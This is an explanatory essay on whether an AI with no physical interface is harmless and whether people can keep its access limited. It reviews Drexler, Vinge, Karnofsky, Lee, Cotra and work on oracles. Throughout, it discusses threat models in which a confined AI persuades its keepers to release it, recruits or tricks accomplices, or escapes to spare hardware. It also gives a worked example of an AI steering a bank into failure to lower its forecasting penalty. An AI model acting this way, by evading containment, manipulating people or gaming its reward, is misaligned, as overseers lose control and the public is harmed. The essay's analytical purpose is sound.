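# Is an AI Without a Physical Interface Harmless, and Can Its Access to the World Be Kept Limited?

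## What it means for an AI to have no physical interface

An artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and the computer it runs on has little effect on its surroundings beyond drawing current and giving off heat. To have a larger effect, the AI needs a connected device, such as a motor or a valve, or a person who acts on its output. Since at least the 1980s, writers on advanced AI have argued over whether people could use a very capable system safely by controlling those connections. Most have had in mind superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but much of the argument also applies to ordinary systems.

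A physical interface is any connection through which an AI's output changes physical things without a person deciding to carry out the change. An AI that can change physical things only through people who decide to act on its output therefore has no physical interface.

### An adviser at the waterworks

Suppose a town's waterworks buys an AI system to advise on running its plant, which filters river water, adds chlorine to kill germs and pumps the water to houses. The AI reads the plant's sensors and calculates how much chlorine the water needs and when pumping costs least. The pumps and valves are actuators, devices that turn a signal into physical action. An industrial control system, the kind of computer system that also runs power grids, pipelines and factories, sends them their signals.

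An AI that calculates the chlorine dose for a town's water has a physical interface if a cable connects it to the control system, so that the dose changes whenever its output changes. It has none if the shift manager reads the figure on a screen and types it in herself, even though the same amount of chlorine enters the water. The town may insist on this second arrangement through a rule of human approval, which means that a person must agree before anything carries out the AI's proposal. The town may also keep an air gap, which physically separates the control computers from all other networks, so that no cable could carry the AI's figures to the pumps even by mistake.

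An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. For example, the manager asks how much chlorine tomorrow's water will need and gets a number. Tool AI is a slightly wider term for an AI that gives people information or proposals and leaves any action to them. It might put a complete pumping plan on the manager's screen every morning without being asked. An agent takes actions itself, step by step, towards a goal that someone has given it. An agent told to cut the electricity bill by a tenth might compare tariffs, write to suppliers, sign a new contract, look at the next bill and then try something else. It does all this without controlling a pump, so an AI can be an agent without being a robot or having any other physical interface.

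### Five levels of access

Access is everything an AI system can reach and change, whether readers, networks, accounts, money, software or machines. At the waterworks it might grow like this, with each level normally including the ones before it:

1. No output that anyone reads. The AI computes its figures and writes them to a disk that nobody opens.
2. Answers that people read. The figures appear on the manager's screen, and she follows them or doesn't.
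3. Access to networks. The AI can fetch a weather forecast, send e-mail and address packets of data to other computers.
4. Accounts, money and software. The AI has log-ins and a budget. It orders chlorine from the supplier, pays the invoice and writes programs that the engineers install.
5. Direct control of machines. The AI's output sets the dosing pump.

Only direct control of machines is a physical interface by design, so "no physical interface" can describe very different systems, at any of the first four levels. A defence of any real product has to start at the level where people read its answers, because hardly anyone would pay for an adviser whose advice nobody reads. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind, and each may be right about their own. Someone who asks what harm a mere program could do is probably picturing a screen in an office, while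 someone who replies that it could hire people or break into computers is picturing a network connection and a bank account.

The upper levels also have unclear boundaries. Suppose a technician once linked the office network to the control system so that he could check the pumps from home. An AI with only network access might then be able to reach a pump, and it would have had a physical interface all along without anyone intending it. Whether an AI at this level has an interface depends on how the whole plant is wired, which the plant's owners may not fully know. Software can make the boundary unclear in a different way. Suppose an engineer looks over a dosing program that the AI wrote, approves it once and installs it, and the program then sets thousands of doses that no person ever sees. The engineer decided to install the program, but arguably no one decided on the doses, so by the definition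 above the program also seems to give the AI a physical interface.

An AI's power, meaning what its actual access lets it do, can be much smaller than its capability, meaning what it could do if it had the means. The waterworks AI might be capable of running every pump in the country, but its power is limited to what it can show one manager on one screen and what she is willing to type.

### Two claims that need separate arguments

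The harmlessness claim is that an AI with no physical interface cannot do serious harm, however intelligent it is. The limited-access claim is that people can keep AI systems' access to the world narrow for as long as they need to. The two are easy to confuse in conversation. Someone who says that such an AI "can't do anything" may, when challenged, reply that "nobody would connect it", which is a claim about what people will do rather than what the AI can do.

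Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose the town's laboratory tests the water every hour, and the manager knows the safe range and ignores any figure outside it, however well the AI argues for it. As an adviser, the AI can do no serious harm. Five years later, the council abolishes the night shift to save money, and an engineer connects the AI to the dosing pump. The harmlessness claim is still true, but it is no longer a reason to think the town is safe, because it covers only systems without a physical interface and this AI now has one.

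Now turn the case round. The law forbids the cable, and for forty years the town obeys. The AI never gets more than its screen. Its figures have been right for so long, however, that nobody checks them any more, and one night it recommends a dose that poisons the town and the manager types it in. Access stayed narrow throughout and the harm came anyway, through a reader. (Some writers go further and treat every answer as a form of influence over whoever reads it.)

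One clear case of an AI causing serious harm solely through the people who read its output would refute the claim that an AI without a physical interface is harmless. Even a long record of AI advisers doing no damage would not settle the hardest part of the claim, which concerns systems far more intelligent than any yet observed. The claim also needs a definition of serious harm. Poisoning a town is serious by any ordinary standard, but people who worry about superintelligence often mean harm to a whole country or to everyone.

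The claim that access can be kept limited is about how companies, governments and users will behave over years. If the danger is a local accident, the claim can fail in one town and still mostly hold elsewhere. If the danger is a single system that nobody can contain once it gets out, nearly every owner has to keep access limited. Anyone who relies on limited access also has to specify how much access they mean and argue that an AI with that much access is harmless. For example, restricting an AI to answers on a screen achieves little if those answers are enough to do the damage.

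### Drexler's confinement and Vinge's reply

The idea of using a superhuman machine from behind a barrier goes back at least to K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. The best-known account of his early view comes from an opponent, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Citing Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), Vinge reports that Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they threatened the human position. According to Vinge, Drexler proposed surrounding them with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Drexler therefore started from the view that the machines were dangerous, not from the claim that an AI without a physical interface is harmless.

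Vinge answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", starting with physical confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in at home with only limited data access to the outside, where the jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about release. Vinge's magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), says only "a way to escape", which could just as well mean a flaw in the lock. The symposium wording is more interesting because it places the weakness in the results that people read and use, which Drexler wanted to let through.

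Vinge's thought experiment is weaker support for his argument than it first appears. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its jailers, a year of its thinking takes about 32 seconds outside. But a jailer who needs one minute to read and answer a message keeps the prisoner waiting for nearly two years. A few years of the prisoner's time therefore allow only two or three exchanges, and the prisoner would have to work out how to influence its jailers while knowing almost nothing about how they were responding. Vinge does suppose that such a mind could last a few weeks of outside time, which is long enough for thousands of messages. The argument is stronger on that timescale, but the number of messages then matters at least as much as the speed of thought. Vinge himself regarded a merely faster mind as the weak form of superhumanity and expected the strong form to differ from us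 more profoundly.

Vinge also argues that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a device clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Earlier in the paper, he argues more broadly that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. He gives no historical example of a ban that failed in this way, and the only prohibition he mentions is from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. His argument is also about bans on building such machines, and a ban on connecting them to things might work better or worse.

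Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) moves away from the picture of an AI in a jail. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including the development of new services. Agents are one class of product, and progress does not depend on them. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. He still proposes boundaries, since he holds that restricting a system's resources and information constrains its capabilities, but he does not assume that the system inside them must want to get out. Vinge's thought experiment relies on readers imagining themselves inside the house, where they would naturally want to get out. Drexler denies that an intelligent system has to resemble a mind at all, or that high intelligence brings broad goals with it.

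Drexler also has an answer to the worry about helpful advice, which is to change what developers optimise the adviser for. Suppose they score the waterworks AI by how good the water turns out to be after it has given its advice. Write *V* for the quality of the water if the manager follows the advice, *V*₀ for the quality if she ignores it, and *p* for the chance that she follows it. The expected score is then *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀. Whenever following the advice would be better than ignoring it, the AI can raise its score by persuading the manager, which raises *p*. If the developers instead score each proposal by how good the water would be if she followed it, the score is *V*, and the AI gains nothing by persuading her. This remedy requires developers to choose that way of scoring and to build a system that actually reflects it. Drexler concedes that competitive pressures may still favour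 systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", and that AI services bring ample other risks, including that they could help bad actors.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrived at a similar idea while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worried about superhuman AI. He explained it to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a phone call and a series of e-mails that the two edited into a transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). His model was Google Maps. The user types in a destination, the program returns a route, and the user can add a constraint and ask again, but the program does not drive the car.

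Karnofsky sketched the general version in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants and turns it into a scoring rule. It predicts the outcome of each possible action on a list from a fixed body of data, scores those outcomes and selects the action with the highest score. The last line reports that action to the user and displays its likely consequences. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. In 2012 he published the distinction between tools and agents as one of his objections to the institute's work.

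One of Tallinn's two main replies was that a powerful system facing a very hard question might seize more computing hardware to answer it, and he asked what would prevent that. Karnofsky thought this was a fair worry about some designs but not about his own, which plugs data into the hardware it already has. He seems to be right, at least about the program as he wrote it, since nothing in the sketch gives it a way to acquire anything.

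Tallinn's other, stronger reply was that someone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the oracle what to do next and then does it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks for the best packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. All the intelligence would still be in the oracle, but the simple loop would make it an agent. Karnofsky granted that this was probably easy to do. He wrote that a program able only to send packets would not necessarily achieve as much as a healthy person with plenty of money, but he thought the arguments that it would find some way to overpower people were probably, though not certainly, correct. In an earlier e-mail he had written that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but driverless taxis have since made that a poor example.

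Tallinn's loop gives network access to a system whose answers people would otherwise read. This is an objection to the claim that access can be kept limited, but it doesn't address what the tool could do if nobody attached the loop. Karnofsky and Tallinn hardly differed on that point. Karnofsky called his own program "an enormously dangerous entity" because whoever ran it could use it for any purpose, and he was more afraid of a person using it to take control of the world than of the program acting outside human control.

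Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed about how much competition mattered. Tallinn expected competing groups to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human, an economic argument that the writer Gwern Branwen later developed at length. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, because the first group to switch on such a system could use it to develop superweapons and would probably win before anyone else caught up. His argument assumes a single early winner, so it doesn't apply if several groups run comparable systems side by side for years.

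## The view that an AI controlling nothing physical can do little harm

*The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), an essay by the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, makes the fullest case that an AI is harmless as long as it controls nothing physical. Lee wrote it the week after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and enslave or kill them. Drexler and Karnofsky did not share Lee's view. Drexler wanted to confine machines because he thought them dangerous, and Karnofsky feared what a person might do with his own tool.

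Lee concedes a good deal to Hinton's side. He sees no reason to doubt that computers will eventually match people at cognitive tasks and perhaps surpass them, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will speed up their own development by improving their own code. He disagrees with the people he calls "singularists", who expect a superintelligence to be able to take over the world simply because it is so intelligent. Taking over the world also requires manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, he writes, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. He recommends "physicalism" instead, by which he means keeping people firmly in control of power plants, factories, robots and drones. (Philosophers use the same word for the unrelated doctrine that everything is physical.)

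Lee doesn't number his arguments, but he has four:

1. A powerful new weapon takes a large industry to build, and an AI starts without one. It would therefore need help from people who have an industry, and they would probably end up controlling the weapon.
2. People owe their power over nature mainly to large societies of specialists and to those specialists' equipment. A lone intellect has neither, so it has little power however intelligent it is.
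3. People maintain the power stations, chips and cables that an AI runs on. An AI that wiped people out would soon stop running, so it could not win that way.
4. A takeover would need accomplices who keep a secret for months or years. People give that kind of loyalty to friends and to people they meet in person, so a program at the other end of a cable would not find enough of them.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that an AI trying to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated, because it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to feed them and robotic parts to connect it to the world. He also doubts that an intelligent machine would want power, which is a separate reason not to worry.

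### Szilard's letter

Lee compares the idea of an AI superweapon with the history of a real one. In 1939, as he tells it, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission made a new kind of bomb possible. Szilard could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars over six years. At the end, President Truman, not the physicists, decided what to do with the bombs.

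The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might build tiny self-copying machines. Lee expects much the same of these. A scientific review in 2006 concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines are feasible, and Lee knows of no meaningful progress since. The closest existing technology is the computer chip, which has features only a few atoms wide, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

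Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar conclusion about existential risk. She puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at a hundred thousand and notes that the project took years even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician. If that many people need years to make a weapon, she argues, we should not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to make a better one. This is a good argument about the first AI systems to pass human level, but it is weaker for a superintelligence, which would be much more intelligent than any person.

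Thinking faster would not remove the need for experiments. Pinker argues that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by engaging with it, at the pace events unfold. Sarah Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, drops her earlier doubts that the industry will create real minds, but still holds that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction" with it. An AI without a laboratory would have to ask somebody to run its experiments and then wait for the results.

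At an event reported by Brown University (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun called current language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He meant that they have no concept of what their actions would do, and he added that producing actions without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. His remark concerns the systems' incompetence rather than their lack of physical controls, and an incompetent system can do plenty of harm once someone connects it to equipment such as a pump.

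Lee's Szilard example is also poor evidence that someone who thinks of a weapon can do little harm. When Szilard wrote his letter, he had about as much control over physical things as an oracle has. He could only offer an idea to a reader, but six years later the bombs destroyed two cities. He had no say in how the government used them, so the example is good evidence that someone who thinks of a weapon will struggle to keep control of it.

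The argument is weaker still if the AI works for a state or company that wants the weapon and already has the laboratories, factories and engineers, because the AI then doesn't need an industry of its own. Lee expects something like this, writing that terrorists, criminals and foreign governments will make AI systems that behave badly because they are "well-aligned with the goals of their creators". Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, objects that armies and governments took decades to grow into their present form, and that nobody can simply install a superintelligence in them. That is a reason to expect delay, but a government that wants the AI's help has time to reorganise.

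Some weapons also need much less new industry than the atomic bomb did. Lee grants that an AI might trick someone into making a virus in an existing biology laboratory. Such a laboratory already has the buildings, equipment and trained staff, and lacks only the design, which an AI could supply.

### A genius in the Stone Age

To show how little power a lone intellect has, Lee imagines sending a modern person back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed by the Neanderthals before he could make a gun. Lee argues that intelligence made humans powerful mainly by letting them form larger and more complex societies, in which some people could specialise in mining or metalworking and make better tools. He quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says that modern industry needs actuators ranging from an oil refinery down to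 a scanning electron microscope, each relying on another layer of tools.

Grace makes the same point with two people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has far more power, and hardly any of it comes from his own intelligence. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, similarly holds that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", in an essay that Florent Crivello summarises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet uses the idea to argue that an AI could not rapidly make itself vastly more intelligent, so he supports one of Lee's premises without necessarily sharing Lee's conclusion.

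Grace also notes that in modern society, people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, a club for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. This shows that money, allies and social standing can matter more than intelligence among people. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the comparison covers only a small part of the relevant range of intelligence.

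Unlike Lee's time traveller, who arrives in a world with no industry, an AI would start in a world full of it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, grants that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London could do very little. Today, however, an AI could rent computing power almost anonymously and pass for a person in text, voice or video. An AI with a bank account could also buy things without knowing how to make them, as Bob can with furniture.

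In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and coordinated against them. If specialisation makes a society powerful, thousands of copies of an AI could specialise too. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge, so she doubts that her argument makes them any less likely to outperform humans.

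She has a better point about what society allows an AI to do. A person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and grant them rights, and people may choose to do none of this for an AI. If an AI's earnings go to its owner, for example, its work won't make it richer. But this is an argument for giving AI systems little access, and it applies only where people actually limit that access. An AI that can only show figures on a screen is much closer to Alice than one that can sign contracts and pay invoices.

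### The people who keep the chips running

Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. In 2023 he knew of few if any robots that could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and robots themselves need people to repair them.

AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years, and that replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience. An AI that killed everyone without first checking that it could do all this work would be risking its own future, the group argues. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying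 about its goals.

Nobody knows how long AI will depend on people in this way. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass it within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of this happening within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

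Much of their disagreement is about repairs and unwritten knowledge. Lee suggested that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. In 2023, Lee had expected capable robots to take decades. By the time of the debate, manufacturers were making humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, though Cotra agreed they were not yet very useful.

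Even if Lee's dates are right, the argument covers only harm that would destroy the AI's own support. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, describes an attempt to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. His team concluded that it would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
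- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

This supports Lee on extinction. But Vermeer's team deliberately set aside lesser harms, including the collapse of society, which could still be among the worst events in history. They judged that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

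In a debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. That is less than 1% of the people alive, so in principle an AI could still have the workers it needs if everyone else died. In practice, a catastrophe would be unlikely to spare exactly those workers because, as Lee pointed out, their jobs are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. Dependence on people therefore gives an AI a strong reason to avoid general destruction, but it doesn't rule out a great deal of harm to people whose work the AI doesn't need.

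The argument from dependence also doesn't establish that an AI *cannot* do serious harm. It shows at most that a prudent AI with long-term goals *would not* do one kind of harm. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving. An AI could also be wrong about which people it needs.

An AI could rule people while still depending on them, as dictators depend on the people who run their power stations. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still needing humans for important physical work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. If they did, the AI would be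 ruling them without any physical interface, because a person would still decide to carry out each instruction.

### Finding accomplices

Lee rejects Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything. He argues that people trust old friends more than strangers, and that talking in person tends to be more persuasive than a phone call or an e-mail. A superintelligence would have no friends or family and could never meet anyone in person. It might trick some gullible people into sending it money or confidential information, but he finds it hard to imagine many of them working for it for years and hiding this from their families.

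Secrecy is the strongest part of this argument, because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each accomplice has a chance *q* of giving the plan away in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* accomplices keep the secret for *t* years is (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). If *q* is 1% and the plan takes three years, ten accomplices have about a 74% chance of keeping the secret, a hundred have about a 5% chance, and a thousand have practically none. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but for any fixed *q* the chance falls exponentially as the group grows. Conversely, Cotra argues that a few willing or coerced helpers would matter a great deal once AI systems needed only hundreds or thousands of people.

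But an AI may not need its helpers to know what they are helping with. In Lee's own example of the virus, the laboratory worker is tricked and so has no secret to keep. Most people on a large project see only their own part of it, and they do it for wages. Nintil argues that an AI no better at manipulating people than the most skilled human con artist would still be dangerous if it also had speed, a huge memory and superior planning.

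People can also come to trust a program without thinking of it as a friend. The waterworks manager who typed in the poisonous dose need only have stopped checking her AI adviser's figures. Since Lee wrote, researchers have run many experiments on how well AI can persuade strangers.

### A conclusion with a condition

Lee's conclusion is more cautious than the claim that such an AI is harmless. He writes that a hostile AI will find it hard "to do too much damage" as long as people stay "firmly in control of assets in the physical world". He fully expects AI systems to attack those assets by hacking. A security expert gave him three leading examples from the previous fifteen years: the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Ukraine's power grid and the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. Lee judged that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging,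 they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat". But that would mean about twenty major attacks a year, each ten times as damaging as the originals, which would be much worse than a nuisance even though it would not end civilisation.

His remedies all limit access. He wants air gaps around safety-critical systems, with human workers on site, and human operators in charge of military drones. He suggests that self-driving cars might need a manual override, and that if nobody can secure them, it may be necessary to limit how many are on the road. Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "Don't build one", which assumes that everyone able to build one will hold back. Both writers' claim that AI will do little harm depends on people keeping its access limited.

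Lee is relaxed about this condition because he expects any takeover to take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course. Building the robots may take that long, but once built they could become dangerous much faster. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. In that case, people would spend those decades installing useful machines and might see little sign of danger until the update.

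## The view that access to people and networks is enough to do harm

Lee's argument depends on people staying in control of machines. His opponents reply that an AI can do serious harm without controlling machines, because people act on what it tells them and anyone with a network connection can do a great deal from a desk. Their argument gets stronger as the AI's access grows, so this section begins with an oracle, which has little access.

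### How an answer changes things

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume for the sake of argument that nothing leaves an oracle's computer except its answers. They point out that even then the oracle "can affect the world through its answers". Its owners can't remove this influence without making the oracle useless, because they want the answers so they can act on them.

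The oracle doesn't need to be persuasive either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. In another study, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with an AI. Over time, the waterworks manager might become less able to check her adviser's figures, even if she wanted to.

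A forecast can also change what it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call such predictions performative and trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy and so prove wrong. For example, a video site prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, so the road fills up.

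In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. If *R*(*x*) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *x*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R* is continuous, then *R*(*x*) = *x* for at least one forecast. This is because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to touch the diagonal. But publishing a forecast that comes true may still have brought about a bad outcome.

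Suppose a struggling bank has a chance *p* of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. A widely trusted AI then announces that the chance is *q*. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a simple model in which the true chance then becomes *αq* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *α* measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. If *p* is 60% and *α* is 0.8, announcing that the bank will certainly fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and raises the chance of failure to 92%.

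Suppose the AI's developers reward it for accurate forecasts. They count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, and penalise the AI by the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast that the AI publishes | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 92% | 0.08 |

The forecast of certain failure has the lowest penalty, so an AI that cared only about its score would publish it and help to ruin the bank, even without any hostility to the bank. If *p* were 40% instead, announcing that the bank was perfectly safe would have the lowest penalty, and would cut the chance of failure to 8%. The scoring rule favours whichever outcome the AI can make more predictable, whether or not people lose their savings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this "steering" from learning, the ordinary way to improve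 predictions.

The problem arises only if developers reward the AI for forecasts that people have already read. An AI that learns from past events gains nothing by steering events, because its answers can't affect outcomes that have already happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke build a similar safeguard into their "counterfactual oracle". A mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. The oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

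This safeguard makes some answers less accurate. In a simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke set each company's profit at 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 when the oracle predicts 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give it.

Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. If a government orders social distancing whenever the AI forecasts many infections, and distancing then prevents them, no single forecast can be right. But the AI can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only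 through the government's decision. It would help less with the bank, where thousands of depositors each make their own decision.

### Readers who want to do harm

Better scoring doesn't help if the reader is the one who intends harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a co-worker unhappy, and it refused. When they wrote that a co-worker might be planning to do this to them and asked which strategies to expect, it supplied a list, which a bully could get by asking the same question.

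Mattsson and colleagues then asked whether an AI could give a cleverer answer that helps only the honest user. They modelled a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the AI can't tell which of them is asking. In almost all such contests, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. An AI that always gives the defender her best strategy therefore lets the attacker find his, provided he can calculate as well as she can and can solve the equations.

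They also give a simpler example, in which two people each choose one of two places to search for treasure and split it equally if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only one of them, the defender, where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, but if it tells both, she gets half again.

The result means that a perfectly helpful public adviser must also give attackers full help, but it leaves room for a fairly safe adviser. In another of the paper's games, the AI raises the defender's average share from a half to three quarters by publishing only some of what it knows, and the attacker learns nothing he can use. Developers can also vet their users. Still, an oracle can do harm without having bad aims, which was also Karnofsky's main fear about his tool.

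### What a remote worker can do

An AI with network access, an account and some money can act without waiting for someone to ask it a question. In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers AI systems that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Remote workers earn and spend money, hire contractors, order goods and persuade others to do things, often without meeting anyone involved. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If they would be dangerous, he argues, so would a comparable population of AI systems without bodies.

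Karnofsky used figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra to estimate how many copies of such a system could run at once. Creating the first system would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computation that created the system could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for one year, which Karnofsky gave as "several hundred million". He put this at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and expected the copies to earn money that would pay for more.

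The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- A system that matches people at intellectual work arrives in about 2036, from one enormous training run.
- Its owner spends as much computation on running copies as on creating the system.
- Each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is a tenth of the central figure in Cotra's report, and with the central figure the answer falls to about 30 million copies.
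- A copy can replace a human remote worker at more or less everything.

More recent estimates start from real hardware. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI compared the amount of text OpenAI's models processed each day with the amount a person processes in a day of reading, writing and thinking. It also looked at how much text a model needed to finish tasks that took people a known time. The result depends heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's would have given only about 100,000 workers.

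A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the memory chips that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 to the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which lists the group's reports, gives their estimate as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Because agents can work through nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate this with the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model. They warn that delays in building data centres could postpone this.

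The hardware for Karnofsky's population may therefore arrive well before 2036. But his figure was for a single system whose owner runs all the copies, while Li and Bye count all the suitable hardware in the world. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The newer figures also measure hours of work, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could slow even millions of automated researchers.

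A large population of AI systems is a danger to everyone only if a large part of it works together against people. Karnofsky acknowledges that he is assuming this cooperation, and leaves the reasons it might happen to other essays. Today, most copies work on separate tasks for separate users. He also accepts that people could switch off the servers, which he thinks would make things harder for the AI systems but isn't very reassuring. Restricting AI to a small part of the world's computers would not reassure him either, because a single system that escaped would then find plenty of spare hardware and little competition for it.

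### A failure of imagination

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people believe in a boxed AI because of "a failure of imagination" in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that people who picture a trapped AI don't even credit it with the ideas they would have in its place. An AI that can talk to users could ask them for help, pay them, trick them or threaten them. It might take over robots, but they think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

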